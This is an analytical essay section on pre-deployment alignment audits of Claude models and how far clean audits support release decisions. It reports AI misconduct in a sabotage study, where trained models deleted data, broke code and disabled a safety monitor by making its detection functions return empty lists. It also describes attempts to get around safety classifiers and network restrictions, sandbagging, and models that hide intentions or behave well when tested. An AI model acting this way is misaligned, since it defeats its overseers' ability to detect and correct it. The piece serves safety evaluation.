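### Audits in release decisions

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release and has tested whether the audit would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mixed them with two benign models. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers, mostly in work for Anthropic. When a user asked one to repair a crashing safety monitor, it stopped the crash by making the monitor's detection functions return empty lists.

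An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly and put the probability that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%.

Without the auditor, the agent would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left this out, and the models' average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. The transcripts that showed sabotage were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with the ordinary Sonnet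 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

The results for the benign models matter more for a claim that a model hides nothing. The auditor gave each of them a probability of sabotage below 50%, which was enough to classify them correctly but far from enough to clear them. He saw some red flags in both and would have followed them up in a real audit. He also knew that he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues leave three harder cases for future work: models that underperform only slightly, models trained to hide their intentions, and models that behave well whenever they notice a test.

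Anthropic draws more confident conclusions about real models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model's overall alignment risk as "very low" and calls Opus 5 Anthropic's most aligned model so far on the automated audit. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered during internal use, monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic judges that these attempts served the user's task and not an independent goal. It also writes that monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging [deliberate underperformance], malicious actions, or oversight evasion".

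The statement about monitoring describes what a search found, and a reader would need the monitor's detection rate to interpret it. The "very low" risk rating is a claim about the model, and Anthropic bases it on more than the audit. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and that Opus 5 has no new concerning properties. If the rating for Fable 5 was too optimistic, the rating for Opus 5 probably is too. Anthropic also says, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the risk is higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. The system card has a section on the assessment's reliability, which covers analyses of the model's internals and possible sandbagging.

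Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes the argument in three parts. The first is what to expect before any audit, given earlier models and training incentives. The second is the alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model couldn't undermine this assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. In the calculation above, these roughly correspond to the starting probability, the empty runs and the chance that the runs would have found something. The third part will become harder to defend as models become more capable.

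### Relying on partial understanding

Nobody completely understands any large language model, so Anthropic has to make release decisions with only a partial understanding of its models. Partial understanding can still improve those decisions by uncovering a problem, as the human auditor did with the saboteurs, or by lowering the probability that one exists when none is found. A weak method can also help if it fails on different models than the other methods do. In the example with a complete blind spot, ten empty runs left a probability of 9%. A second method that caught half of the remaining 85 models would lower it to about 4.5%. Interpretability is a natural candidate for that second method, since a model can control its output more easily than its activations.

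A developer can also plan for the audit to be wrong. Google DeepMind describes two ways to argue that a misaligned model is safe, neither of which requires proof that the model hides nothing. One is to argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, and the other is to argue that safeguards would prevent that harm even if the model tried to cause it.

Critics doubt that the methods fail independently. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also says that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. The critique argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify,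 but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. If the second method in the example shared the first's blind spot, it would catch none of the 85 models and the probability would stay at 9%.

Interpretability tools also have weaknesses as a second method. They lowered the agent's success on AuditBench's more secretive models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations didn't help agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. This gives auditors something to investigate, but finding no such awareness would be weak evidence that the model has none.

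The critics have the better argument about the audits themselves. Published success rates for agents working alone range from 13% for the single investigator to 58% with AuditBench's best tool, and even the human auditor's perfect score was against saboteurs that made no effort to hide. None of these results shows how often an audit would catch a capable model that recognised the audit and tried to pass. Anthropic's "very low" risk estimate must therefore depend heavily on its view that such a model is unlikely to exist yet, or couldn't keep up the deception. That view may well be right, but a clean audit adds little support for it. Anthropic could make its clean audits more informative by running the same audit on models with planted and concealed sabotage, and publishing how many it missed beside each result.
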